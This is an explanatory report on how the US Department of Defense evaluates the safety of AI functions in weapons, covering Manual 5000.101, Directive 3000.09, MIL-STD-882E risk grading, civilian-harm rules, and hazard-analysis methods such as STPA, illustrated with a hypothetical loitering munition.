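# Safety evaluation of critical AI functions in weapons and autonomous military platforms

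## How weapons that contain AI are evaluated before use

Safety evaluation of critical AI functions means finding out, before a weapon or an uncrewed military vehicle enters service, whether the tasks it leaves to artificial intelligence (AI) could fail in ways that kill or injure the wrong people or destroy equipment. It draws on safety engineering and military testing, which are both decades older than the neural networks now used in some weapons. Safety engineers search a design for ways it could cause an accident and try to remove them. Military testers try out the finished or partly finished machine and report whether it does its job. Many of the rules for AI in weapons adapt rules that these engineers and testers already followed.

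The US Department of Defense publishes the most detailed rules of this kind. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War, a secondary name based on an executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This report calls it the Department of Defense or the Pentagon.

### What AI does in a weapon

Some AI functions recognise targets. A classifier, for example, is a program that sorts what a camera or radar picks up into categories such as tanks and buses. Other functions steer a vehicle, hold its course when satellite navigation fails, or keep it from colliding with aircraft and people. Others are used in command posts, where they sift intelligence and propose targets to officers. This last use is growing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, described a plan to field AI tools for battle management,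 decision support and targeting, and a revised targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

A hypothetical loitering munition, called the example munition from here on, helps to distinguish these jobs. It is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to strike. A learned classifier recognises targets and a learned navigation program steers. "Learned" means that engineers fitted the program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A conventional fuze, with no AI in it, sets off the warhead. An error in the classifier could direct the munition at a bus, and an error in navigation could bring it down on friendly troops. The fuze can fail in the same ways as other conventional fuzes.

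*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Pentagon's rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines the two separately. An AI-enabled system is any hardware, application or data system that runs wholly or partly on AI, while an autonomous system has the authority to make decisions without human intervention. The example munition is AI-enabled in every case, but it is an autonomous weapon only if it may attack without an operator's approval. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. Some ships' guns, in their automatic mode, use hand-written rules to track and fire on incoming missiles. In January 2023, a defense official said that not every autonomous weapon will contain AI, though AI will probably play a larger part (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

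Everyday usage is looser than the glossary's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. This confusion matters to evaluators because AI and autonomy raise different problems. AI introduces behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed and that engineers cannot check line by line, while autonomy removes the person who might have caught a mistake.

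### Hazards, mishaps and system safety

System safety is the engineering discipline that finds hazards, reduces their risk and records what risk is left. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. The US military calls such an accident a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or loss. Risk combines how severe the mishap would be with how probable it is.

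Suppose the example munition's navigation program was trained on images of farmland and towns, and loses track of its position over snow. That weakness is a hazard from the day engineers finish the program, even if the munition never flies in winter. If it flies in winter and crashes among the soldiers who launched it, the crash is a mishap. The risk depends on how many people such a crash could kill and how often the army expects to launch over snow, so the same flaw carries more risk in Norway than in the Gulf. To reduce the risk, engineers might retrain the program, add a second navigation aid or forbid launches over snow. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk, and a named official must accept it before the weapon goes into use.

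The Pentagon's standard for system safety is MIL-STD-882E, published in 2012. It sets out how programs identify hazards, how they grade the risk of each, and who may accept the remaining risk. It applies to military systems generally, whether or not they contain AI.

### Three kinds of testing, and a safety review

Developmental testing looks for faults and checks the weapon against its specification while engineers are still designing it. The contractor and the government's program office do most of the testing, under a program manager who is responsible for the purchase. For the example munition, engineers might run the classifier on thousands of stored images and fly the airframe with an inert warhead. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees this work for selected programs. The Under Secretary approves the developmental test strategy for one class of major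 programs and advises on the other selected programs, according to *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general rules for operational and live-fire testing.

In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon in realistic conditions to see whether they can carry out their mission with it. Instruction 5000.98 requires trained operators and a system that represents the production or fielded version. The conditions must cover natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes, and the threats the weapon is expected to face during its life. For the example munition, a soldier now fires it from a launcher at night, against vehicles under camouflage nets, while its radio is jammed. Operational test agencies designated by the military services run these tests.

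Live-fire test organisations examine whether a system survives attack (survivability) and whether a weapon destroys its targets (lethality). For the example munition, lethality testing would include setting off the real warhead against a real vehicle. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on both operational and live-fire testing. The Director chooses which programs come under central oversight, monitors their tests and reports on them independently.

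All these kinds of testers share data. Instruction 5000.98 directs operational and live-fire testers to use relevant contractor and developmental results as much as possible, and requires a formal scoring process to decide whether data from a combined event are good enough for their purposes. Dedicated operational and live-fire events must still take place. The scoring process must also recheck data it accepted earlier, in case a later change to hardware or software has undermined them. This requirement affects weapons with a learned classifier more than most, because every retraining is a software change and may alter how the classifier responds to images it used to get right.

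Boards of safety specialists within the services, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, conduct a separate safety review. They examine a weapon's design, hazard analyses and test evidence, and judge whether troops can store, carry and fire it with acceptable risk. For weapons that several services will use, a joint process brings the reviewers together. *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's official list of instructions, places the rule for that process, Instruction 5000.69 of August 2023, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and Instruction 5000.98 under the testing Director. A weapon can do well in operational testing and badly in safety review if, for example, it never misses but arms itself too close to the launch crew.

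### The directive on autonomy and the 2024 testing rules

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons on crewed and uncrewed platforms. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This is narrower than the testing manual's "autonomous system", which also includes an unarmed, uncrewed truck that drives itself. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It does not prohibit any particular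 weapon, Breaking Defense reported in 2023. It requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless a specific exemption applies, according to the Pentagon text in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*.

The 2023 directive may already have been replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directed the Secretary of Defense to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon's official list, *DoW Directives*, still carried the 2023 version on 13 August 2026, but the deadline for the update fell in early September.

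Instruction 5000.98 took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced the rules on operational and live-fire testing in an older general instruction, 5000.89. The Pentagon issued five manuals with the same date, on software, survivability and lethality, test plans, AI, and computer models. A guidebook on developmental testing of AI followed in February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

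### Manual 5000.101

The manual on AI is the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which applies Instruction 5000.98 to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Douglas Schmidt approved it as Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Pentagon's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual on 11 July 2026 with its original date and no change number, and the Pentagon's list of 5 September showed no amendment to Instruction 5000.98.

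The manual covers systems that come through the Pentagon's normal acquisition process, non-standard ones such as missile defence, and secret programs under special access controls. Its procedures, however, centre on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, such as images labelled "tank" or "truck". The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal, to generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code, or to "other advanced types of AI". The Pentagon has promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature.

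Under this boundary, the manual could cover only some of the AI in the example munition. It covers a classifier that learned from labelled images. It covers the navigation program if the program learned from recordings of human pilots, but not if it learned by trial and error in a simulator, although the program would do the same job and could cause the same harm by doing it badly. The simulator-trained program would still have to be tested, because Instruction 5000.98 applies to weapons whatever their software, but its testers would lack procedures written for that kind of AI.

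The manual's exclusion of generative AI looks more awkward now than it did in 2024. When the Pentagon announced its new targeting tools in June 2026, its chief digital and AI officer described an "interoperable network of AI agents", NDTV reported. AI agents today mostly run on generative models, and if these do, the department's manual for testing AI does not cover them. The manual is also slightly inconsistent, since it lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must allow for, but its glossary defines them as a fault in "generated content".

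Developers fit the model on a training set and tune it on a validation set. They share a test set with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set to themselves. This set must share no instances with the others, represent operational conditions, and include material unlike the training data, so that testers can see how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. For the example munition, an evaluator might hold back images of vehicles in a desert that the developers never photographed. Without an independent set, the classifier could score highly just because it had learned the developers' pictures.

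Manual 5000.101 suggests particular tests for the AI model alone (the text reads "may include") but requires those it names for the model together with its sensors, other software and human crew. The required tests include an evaluation of the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities in the system. Where applicable, testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a different computer, since the compressed model may not perform quite as the original did in the laboratory. Each program also needs a plan for monitoring the weapon in service that identifies changes in the design or surroundings that may call for new tests.

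The manual addresses safety mainly in two places. One is paragraph 3.3.a.(2), which lists system safety, alongside interpretability and security, among the matters whose evaluation must inform the testers' judgement of operational effectiveness and suitability, which is roughly whether the weapon does its job and whether troops can use and maintain it. The paragraph explains system safety only by example: minimising AI accidents, mistakes or misuse that could cause unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems". The examples do not include bystanders. Safety here contributes to a verdict on whether the weapon works, and the manual sets no separate safety threshold that a weapon must meet.

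The other relevant provision, paragraph 4.1.a.(10), applies at the planning stage. A program sets out its testing in a test and evaluation master plan or an equivalent strategy, and for an AI-enabled or autonomous system that document must include a "system safety evaluation strategy to assess safety concerns within AI critical functions". The requirement is only one sentence long. The manual doesn't define "system safety" or "AI critical function" or say what the strategy must contain, so each program has to decide which functions to cover and how deeply. It also omits MIL-STD-882E from its references. Testers are, however, to help the program manager write contracts that secure access to system safety assurance documents, which gives them a way to obtain the safety engineers' work.

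## Which harms count as accidents when the system is built to kill

A loitering munition that works properly kills the people its operator chose to attack, so its evaluators cannot treat every injury as something to prevent, as the engineers of a lift or a medical scanner can. The evaluators need a rule for deciding which deaths count against the weapon's safety before they can say which AI functions are dangerous.

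The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, supplies most of the rule for deciding which harms count as accidents. The Department of Defense's original *System Safety* (2012) defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. No armed weapon meets this definition, because a live warhead is itself such a condition. But the standard counts harm as a mishap only if it is *unintentional*. Engineers who follow it work to prevent mishaps, so their calculations exclude the intended destruction of a target.

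The standard doesn't require every mishap to be prevented either. It defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible official is willing to accept without further safeguards. System safety aims for acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost, so a safeguard that made the example munition useless in combat would not be required.

### Grading a mishap

The standard grades each potential mishap for severity and probability. A mishap needs to meet only one of the criteria listed for a severity level to qualify for that level.

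| Severity category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three personnel in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
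| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The top category has no upper limit, so a munition that kills one soldier scores 1, as does a munition that kills forty bus passengers or the loss of a $10 million uncrewed aircraft over empty sea. By contrast, the British Ministry of Defence's counterpart, Defence Standard 00-56, defines harm only as an adverse impact on people, as Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

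The standard describes probability in words, and programs must use these descriptions unless their service formally approves others. The numerical ranges come from an appendix that is only guidance.

| Probability level | For one item over its life | Example range |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
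| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may never occur | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | None |

Level F is for hazards that engineers have removed from the design. Doctrine, training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a mishap to that level. If the example munition's navigation fails over snow, an order forbidding launches over snow may make a crash rarer, but the hazard still cannot be rated Level F.

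A matrix then turns the two grades into a risk level. The higher levels need acceptance by more senior officials.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
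| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The assessed risk depends on how engineers measure exposure. The appendix lets them divide expected mishaps by missile firings, flight hours, miles, years of service or another measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the example munition's navigation program will crash it onto friendly troops and kill someone once in every 1,250 launches. The probability per launch is 0.0008, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. If each flight lasts half an hour, the same crashes occur once in every 625 flight hours. That rate is 0.0016, which is Occasional, so the risk is High. Programs must document the numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can at least find out which measure they chose.

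The Remote band is also so wide that engineers could make the crash 500 times rarer, at one in 625,000 launches, and still report a Serious risk.

### The 2023 change on civilian harm

In August 2022 the Secretary of Defense issued an action plan to reduce civilian harm from US military operations. Action 4.k required officials to update MIL-STD-882E by the end of fiscal year 2023 so that safety reviews of future weapons would cover features that help protect civilians. The plan gave three examples: render safe (making a weapon harmless after use), a pre-planned abort after launch, and scalable yield (an explosive effect that the user can turn down). The Pentagon issued Change 1 to the standard on 27 September 2023, three days before the deadline. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) sets out the new wording.

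The standard's foreword now commits the department to "mitigating risk of civilian harm". A new definition of civilian harm covers civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations during hostilities, as well as, as far as practicable, effects on the services and infrastructure that civilians depend on. The standard also now lists civilian-harm requirements as an example of those a program must identify, write into the weapon's specification and pass down to subcontractors.

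The 2012 text already told engineers to consider effects on the public when they looked for hazards. Civilian harm is a new category that does not depend on intent, because its definition lacks the word "unintentional". If planners expect a strike to kill a passer-by and it does, the death is civilian harm even if it is not a mishap.

The change is modest, though. Hales lists no amendment to the severity categories, the probability levels or the matrix, which still grade mishaps. The new wording she quotes does not include render safe, post-launch abort or scalable yield. Whoever writes the example munition's requirements would have to add an abort command, and a program could meet that requirement in full without ever estimating how many civilians the munition would kill when it worked.

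Pentagon officials have described a broader role for engineers. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) list sensors that support positive identification, models of collateral damage and AI targeting tools among the ways engineering can reduce civilian harm. On that view, reducing civilian harm is part of designing the example munition's classifier from the start. The April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine also contains new material on civilian harm mitigation, NDTV reported, but it guides the people who choose targets rather than those who design weapons.

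The same two officials reported in DeLuca and Vega (2024), *MIL-STD-882E*, that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a revised edition, 882F, would follow if the department decided to keep the standard. The commercial catalogue GlobalSpec still lists the version with Change 1, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current.

### Unintended engagements

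Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a narrower focus than the safety standard. Its definition of an unintended engagement covers both force against unintended targets and unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm to bystanders or their property beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

Such an engagement can happen without a malfunction. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 directive's causes of failure included coding errors, human error, jamming, enemy decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revised directive repeats the list. If an enemy paints a bus to look like a missile carrier, a classifier that performs exactly as it did in the laboratory can still fail in the directive's sense.

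### Four cases

The example munition hits the truck its operator selected, and the blast also kills two people walking past. If planners foresaw the deaths, the question is whether the attack was legal under the law of war, which forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The munition hit the selected target, so there is no performance failure. The strike is an unintended engagement only if the harm exceeded the limits in the directive.

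It is less clear whether the two deaths count as a mishap, but they seem not to. The definition used for accident reporting, which the U.S. Air Force quotes from Instruction 6055.07, requires an "unplanned event", and a strike is planned. The safety standard specifically extends its definition to environmental damage from planned events, which suggests that it excludes other foreseen harm from such events. The deaths could be called unintentional, since nobody wanted them, but the better reading seems to leave them to commanders and lawyers.

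Deaths from a strike count as a mishap, and as evidence of a performance failure, if the warhead threw fragments twice as far as its specification allowed and the planners had relied on that specification. Whether the strike was lawful depends on what the planners could reasonably have known. Even a lawful strike can cause harm that Pentagon policy seeks to reduce. The department's 2023 instruction on civilian harm is based on strategic and moral considerations as well as legal ones, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation*.

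In 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American jet after mistaking them for missiles. The crews launched deliberately but did not mean to kill friendly aircrew, so the deaths count as mishaps of Catastrophic severity. The shootdowns were also clearly unintended engagements, and they were performance failures even if every component met its specification, because telling aircraft from missiles is part of the system's job. The law of war is less relevant here, because its targeting rules mainly protect civilians and people who are out of the fight. If one of the aircraft had been an airliner, lawyers would ask whether the crew took feasible precautions to verify the target.

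An interceptor that fails to fire at a real missile has had a performance failure. People may die where the missile lands, but their deaths do not fit comfortably under "unintentional" because the enemy meant to kill them. There was also no unintended engagement, because the interceptor used no force, and the law of war would normally apply to the attacker's conduct. If the interceptor's motor ignited on the launch rail and burned the crew, the burns would be a separate mishap.

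Evaluators who looked only at mishaps would therefore see only some of the effects of a design change. Suppose engineers raise the confidence threshold at which an air-defence classifier labels a track as a missile. The system will probably fire at fewer friendly aircraft and let more missiles through. The risk matrix would include only the first effect, so operational testers would have to catch the second.

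**A munition explodes in storage.** The explosion is a mishap in war or peace. It is Catastrophic if it kills a soldier and Critical if it destroys only an empty $2 million depot. It involves no engagement, intended or unintended, and ordinarily raises no law-of-war question. It is not a performance failure in the sense of a failed mission, although the munition may have failed a requirement to withstand heat or shock. For the example munition, investigators would start with the explosive and the conventional fuze, and the classifier would probably be irrelevant.

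### The argument from inherent risk

The missed missile shows a limit of counting only accidents. Four engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig propose a wider account in *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026). They apply ideas from automated driving to weapons, using the example of a ground-based air-defence system stationed among civilians.

Braun and colleagues start from the claim that an air-defence system carries risk even when nothing malfunctions, because debris from a successful interception has to land somewhere. They borrow the term "inherent risk" from research on driverless cars, where engineers cannot foresee every traffic situation and so can reduce some risks but never remove them. This is hard to dispute, but calling a risk "inherent" can excuse harm that people could have reduced. Commanders choose where to put the launchers and designers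 choose the warhead, and both choices affect how much debris falls on houses. Braun and colleagues accept that designers can control part of the risk, but an evaluator would still want to know how large that part is before agreeing that the rest is unavoidable.

Braun and colleagues then divide risk into three categories: unintended harm by the system, intended harm to whatever poses the threat, and harm from the external threat. They count collateral damage as unintended harm, which engineers should reduce. On the reading of MIL-STD-882E given above, foreseen collateral damage is not counted as a mishap, so engineers would have to do more under the paper's approach than under the standard. Braun and colleagues exclude intended harm from safety work because reducing it would defeat the weapon's purpose, and leave it to military decisions and the law governing the conduct of war.

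Excluding intended harm is difficult when a weapon uses a learned classifier. If an operator tells the example munition to attack tanks and it destroys a tractor that the classifier labelled "tank", the attack looks like intended harm inside the software. Only someone who knows what the object was can categorise the harm correctly. Evaluators can still separate intended from unintended harm if they always count misidentification as unintended, but they must first estimate how often the classifier is wrong, which is the hardest measurement to make.

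The final premise is that the calculation should include the external threat. There would be little reason to accept falling debris without a threat, but a severe threat might, on balance, justify or even require the system. Braun and colleagues therefore compare a city with the air-defence system to the same city without it. They concede that the threat is extremely hard to calculate, because it depends on what an adversary will do and because peace may turn to war, or war to peace, during the decades that development can take.

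That concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. A missile-defense battery might prevent half of all deaths from missile attacks, while its debris kills one resident a year. If analysts expect 100 attack deaths a year without the battery, it would save 50 people and kill one. If they expect one attack death a year, it would kill more people than it saves. The engineering is identical in both cases. The verdict depends entirely on the intelligence estimate, so an official who wants the system can get it approved by assuming a greater threat.

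Fairness is a further difficulty because the people under the debris may not be the people the battery protects. Braun and colleagues reply that they weigh benefit and damage within a single scenario, so a good result in one place cannot offset a bad one elsewhere. But even within one scenario, some people can benefit while others are harmed. Their paper is a conceptual proposal with no survey or accident data, and their hope that explicit balancing will win public acceptance remains untested.

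### Who decides what is acceptable

Koopman and Widen focus on whose judgement counts. In an appendix on existing definitions, they observe that MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from harmful conditions but sets acceptable risk as the working goal. One can defend this because a weapon cannot be free of harmful conditions, and the standard directs engineers to try to reduce risk before accepting it. They should eliminate a hazard if they can, then alter the design, then add protective features, then warning devices, and rely on signs, procedures and training last. For the two worst severities, they should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone. Under these rules, telling operators to watch for classifier errors would be a weak safeguard.

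The second premise is that an identified official decides what risk is acceptable, without reference to the norms of society or industry. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, instead calls a risk unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". However, a military official answers to an elected government, while a car maker mostly decides for itself what society's moral concepts require. The military standard, MIL-STD-882E, also requires a representative of the weapon's users to concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. That person represents the military command, and the procedure includes no representative for residents under the flight path. Change 1 to the standard defined civilians and included them in the requirements, but it did not change who must agree to a risk.

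Koopman and Widen explain the arrangement by the trade-offs of combat, where commanders may accept a risk that has not been reduced because they expect the weapon's benefit to outweigh it, especially if they need the weapon urgently. The main part of their paper, which is about driverless cars, could support an objection to this reasoning. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and argue that many people would reject it. They propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is a limit on net risk.

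For the example munition, a constraint might forbid any attack within 200 metres of a hospital, however valuable the target. This would protect bystanders when the benefit of an attack is overestimated. It would also make some munitions turn away from real threats, which is the same kind of failure as the interceptor that does not fire. Koopman and Widen drew their evidence from robotaxis, which can often stop safely when uncertain, and they suggest only that their definitions might inform other autonomous systems. For a weapon, someone would still have to set the distance and decide whether the limit applies when a missile launcher is parked beside the hospital.

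## What makes an AI function safety-critical

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires a safety strategy for "AI critical functions" but does not define them. Under US policy, the term could mean either safety-critical functions, a category from MIL-STD-882E, or mission-critical functions, a category from rules that protect weapons against sabotage and tampered parts.

### Critical to safety or critical to the mission

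The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E, a Department of Defense standard, defines a safety-critical function as one "whose failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result in a mishap" of Catastrophic or Critical severity, the two worst grades. A function whose worst mishap would be Marginal or Negligible is only "safety-related".

The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks (TSN)* (2012) aims to reduce the risk that design weaknesses, or sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups, will impair the military's ability to fight. Programs use a criticality analysis to identify the functions that need this protection. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Function/Component Risk Assessment* treats the resulting risk assessment as part of supply-chain risk management.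 A new edition of the instruction, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), took effect in February 2024, so "mission critical function" was a current Pentagon term when the testing manual appeared that December.

On the mission reading, a function is critical if losing it would impair the mission, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A program that decides which pictures an unarmed reconnaissance drone sends back is critical to the mission but not to safety, because its failure would waste the flight but injure nobody. The example munition's target classifier is critical to both. If the munition also had a program that steered it away from friendly helicopters, that program would be critical to safety, because a collision could kill a helicopter crew. It would arguably not be critical to the mission, since the munition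 could hit every target without it.

The two policies also focus on different causes of failure. A safety engineer worries that the classifier will mistake a snow-covered tractor for a tank, while a supply-chain analyst worries that someone has altered the chip it runs on. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks (TSN)* (2018), an earlier version of the current instruction, limited its procedures to information and communications technology components, so it fits hardware tampering much better than classification errors.

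The manual's wording gives some support to the mission reading. "Safety concerns within AI critical functions" sounds like an instruction to look for safety problems in functions that are already critical for some other reason. The manual also bases test planning on mission-based risk assessments, which combine risks to users, the acquisition program and military operations. However, this reading could exclude the helicopter-avoidance program, which would be strange for a safety requirement.

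The safety-critical function is therefore the better starting point. A program could also include its mission-critical functions, but these should add mostly minor hazards, because any function that could kill someone ought to be on the list already. NASA combines the two ideas and calls something safety-critical if it could cause or lead to "severe injury, major damage, or mission failure". That definition probably suits a space probe, where losing the mission often means losing the equipment, but it suits the example munition less well because the munition destroys itself when it works.

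### Functional hazard analysis

Engineers find safety-critical functions mainly through a functional hazard analysis. They list what a system does, ask how each function could go wrong, and grade the harm that would follow. MIL-STD-882E describes this analysis as Task 208, which contractors must perform only if their contract requires it. If a contract invokes the standard without naming any tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. The contractor must then still look for hazards systematically, but doesn't have to perform a functional hazard analysis.

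The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), guidance for programs and their contractors, breaks the analysis into steps. It also warns that virtually all safety review authorities expect such an analysis, so leaving it out of the contract may only postpone the work.

Analysts first list the functions described in the specifications and the functions they think the system can perform, then reconcile the two lists. The second list is especially useful for commercial parts, which may have functions that nobody on the program asked for. Suppose the example munition contains a commercial flight computer that flies a drone back to its launch point when the radio link fails. This feature is sensible on a camera drone, but on the munition it would bring a live warhead back to the launch crew.

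This step is harder for a learned classifier. The classifier may be specified to recognise armoured vehicles, but no document lists everything else it responds to. Analysts can therefore record "labels the wrong object" as a failure without being able to list all the wrong objects in advance.

Next, analysts ask how each function could fail. The joint guidance lists four types of failure: the function is unavailable, malfunctions, happens out of sequence, or happens at the wrong time. The table below applies these to the example munition, combines the last two, and adds the question of whether anyone can stop the function. In this version, an operator watches the munition's video and must approve each attack.

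| Function | Absent | Wrong | Early, late or out of order | Cannot be stopped | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate (learned) | Crashes on people below | Strays over friendly troops and crashes | Turns too late and hits a building | Continues its dive after an abort | Catastrophic |
| Recognise targets (learned) | Attacks nothing | Labels a bus as a tank | Labels a tank after it has moved beside a bus | Keeps proposing targets after the search ends | Catastrophic |
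| Relay the operator's commands (radio) | Abort never arrives | Approval reaches the wrong munition | Abort arrives after impact | Repeats an old approval | Catastrophic |
| Arm and detonate the warhead (conventional fuze) | Leaves an unexploded warhead on the ground | Explodes during loading | Explodes beside the launch crew | Stays armed after an abort | Catastrophic |
| Record video for later study | No recording | Unreadable recording | Gaps in the recording | Fills the computer's memory | Depends on the design |

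Failures of the same function can differ greatly in severity. If a classifier recognises nothing, the mission fails without a mishap, but if it labels a bus as a tank, the error could kill everyone on board. The guidance assigns each function the severity of its worst failure, so the classifier is Catastrophic. Task 208 also includes an estimate of probability, but this does not affect whether a function is safety-critical, so a classifier that mislabels only one bus in ten million is still safety-critical.

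The video recorder is harmless if it has its own computer, but if it shares memory with the navigation program, a full memory could stop the munition from steering. Analysts therefore next assign each function to the hardware and software that perform it, down to individual software modules, to check whether the design separates harmless functions from dangerous ones. The contractor must update the analysis whenever the design or its use changes. Removing the recorder's computer to save money, for example, would require an update.

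Four of the five functions are clearly safety-critical, and two of those, navigation and target recognition, use AI. These two would be the "AI critical functions" in the example munition's test strategy. Evaluators who looked only at them would miss the radio, which carries the abort command that could save people from a classifier error.

The table also shows that the label "safety-critical" barely distinguishes between the parts of a small weapon, because nearly everything the munition does could kill someone. The analysis is more useful for tracing how each failure would cause harm than for producing a short list of critical functions.

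### System-theoretic process analysis

A functional hazard analysis mostly examines functions one at a time, although Task 208 also covers the interfaces between them. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the interactions between functions. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and programs use commands and feedback to keep the system out of dangerous states. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends STPA for autonomous systems and describes four steps, taken from a 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas.

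Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. A loss can be anything of value to a stakeholder, including a failed mission, so STPA can cover an interceptor that fails to fire as well as one that hits a friendly aircraft. For the example munition, one loss is the death of someone the operator did not choose to attack. The corresponding hazard is that the munition dives at an object the operator did not approve. Analysts turn this hazard into a constraint that the munition must dive only at the approved object.

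Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The operator sends approvals and abort commands to the munition and receives video labeled by the classifier. The navigation program commands the motor and control surfaces and receives the target's position from the classifier. The diagram includes the operator because operator confusion, like motor failure, can cause an accident.

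**Unsafe control actions.** Analysts consider four ways each command in the drawing could be unsafe. For example, the navigation program's command to dive may be unsafe if it isn't given and a missile launcher keeps firing, or if it is given and the object is a bus. The command may also come too early, before a friendly patrol has moved away, or last too long, so that the munition keeps diving after the operator has sent an abort.

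In the last step of STPA, analysts work out causal scenarios, which are the ways each unsafe command could come about. These scenarios can include accidents in which nothing has broken.

Suppose the operator sees an army truck and approves an attack. During the dive, smoke hides the truck for four seconds and the classifier loses it. When the view clears, the classifier finds a farmer's truck at the edge of the smoke and correctly labels it "truck". The navigation program steers toward the object with that label, and the fuze detonates on impact. The munition kills a farmer whom nobody chose to attack, even though the operator approved a legitimate target, the radio worked, and every component met its specification.

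The problem is that nobody decided whether the approval to attack applied to one particular truck or to any truck. Engineers could fix it by cancelling the approval whenever the classifier loses the target, so that the munition breaks off and needs new approval to attack. On a smoky battlefield, the munition might then abandon many good attacks, and operational testers would need to measure how often this happens.

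A careful functional hazard analysis might also find the lost truck, perhaps as an approval that remains active for too long. But an analyst who looked only at the classifier would record a correct label and miss the problem. STPA makes this oversight less likely because it requires analysts to ask what each command depends on in the rest of the system.

The guidebook supports the method with a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas. Experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after it had completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before its flight tests. They found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. In some cases, it was unclear how control should pass between the human and the software. The manoeuvre meant to make that transfer safe was potentially unsafe, and the protection for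 keeping the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate.

This is good evidence that the earlier reviews missed real problems. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because the guidebook doesn't describe a second team re-examining the aircraft by conventional means. New experts given enough time might have found some of the same issues. The 49 changes were also to test procedures, which MIL-STD-882E ranks among the least effective ways to reduce risk. They may have made the flight tests safer without making the aircraft safer in service.

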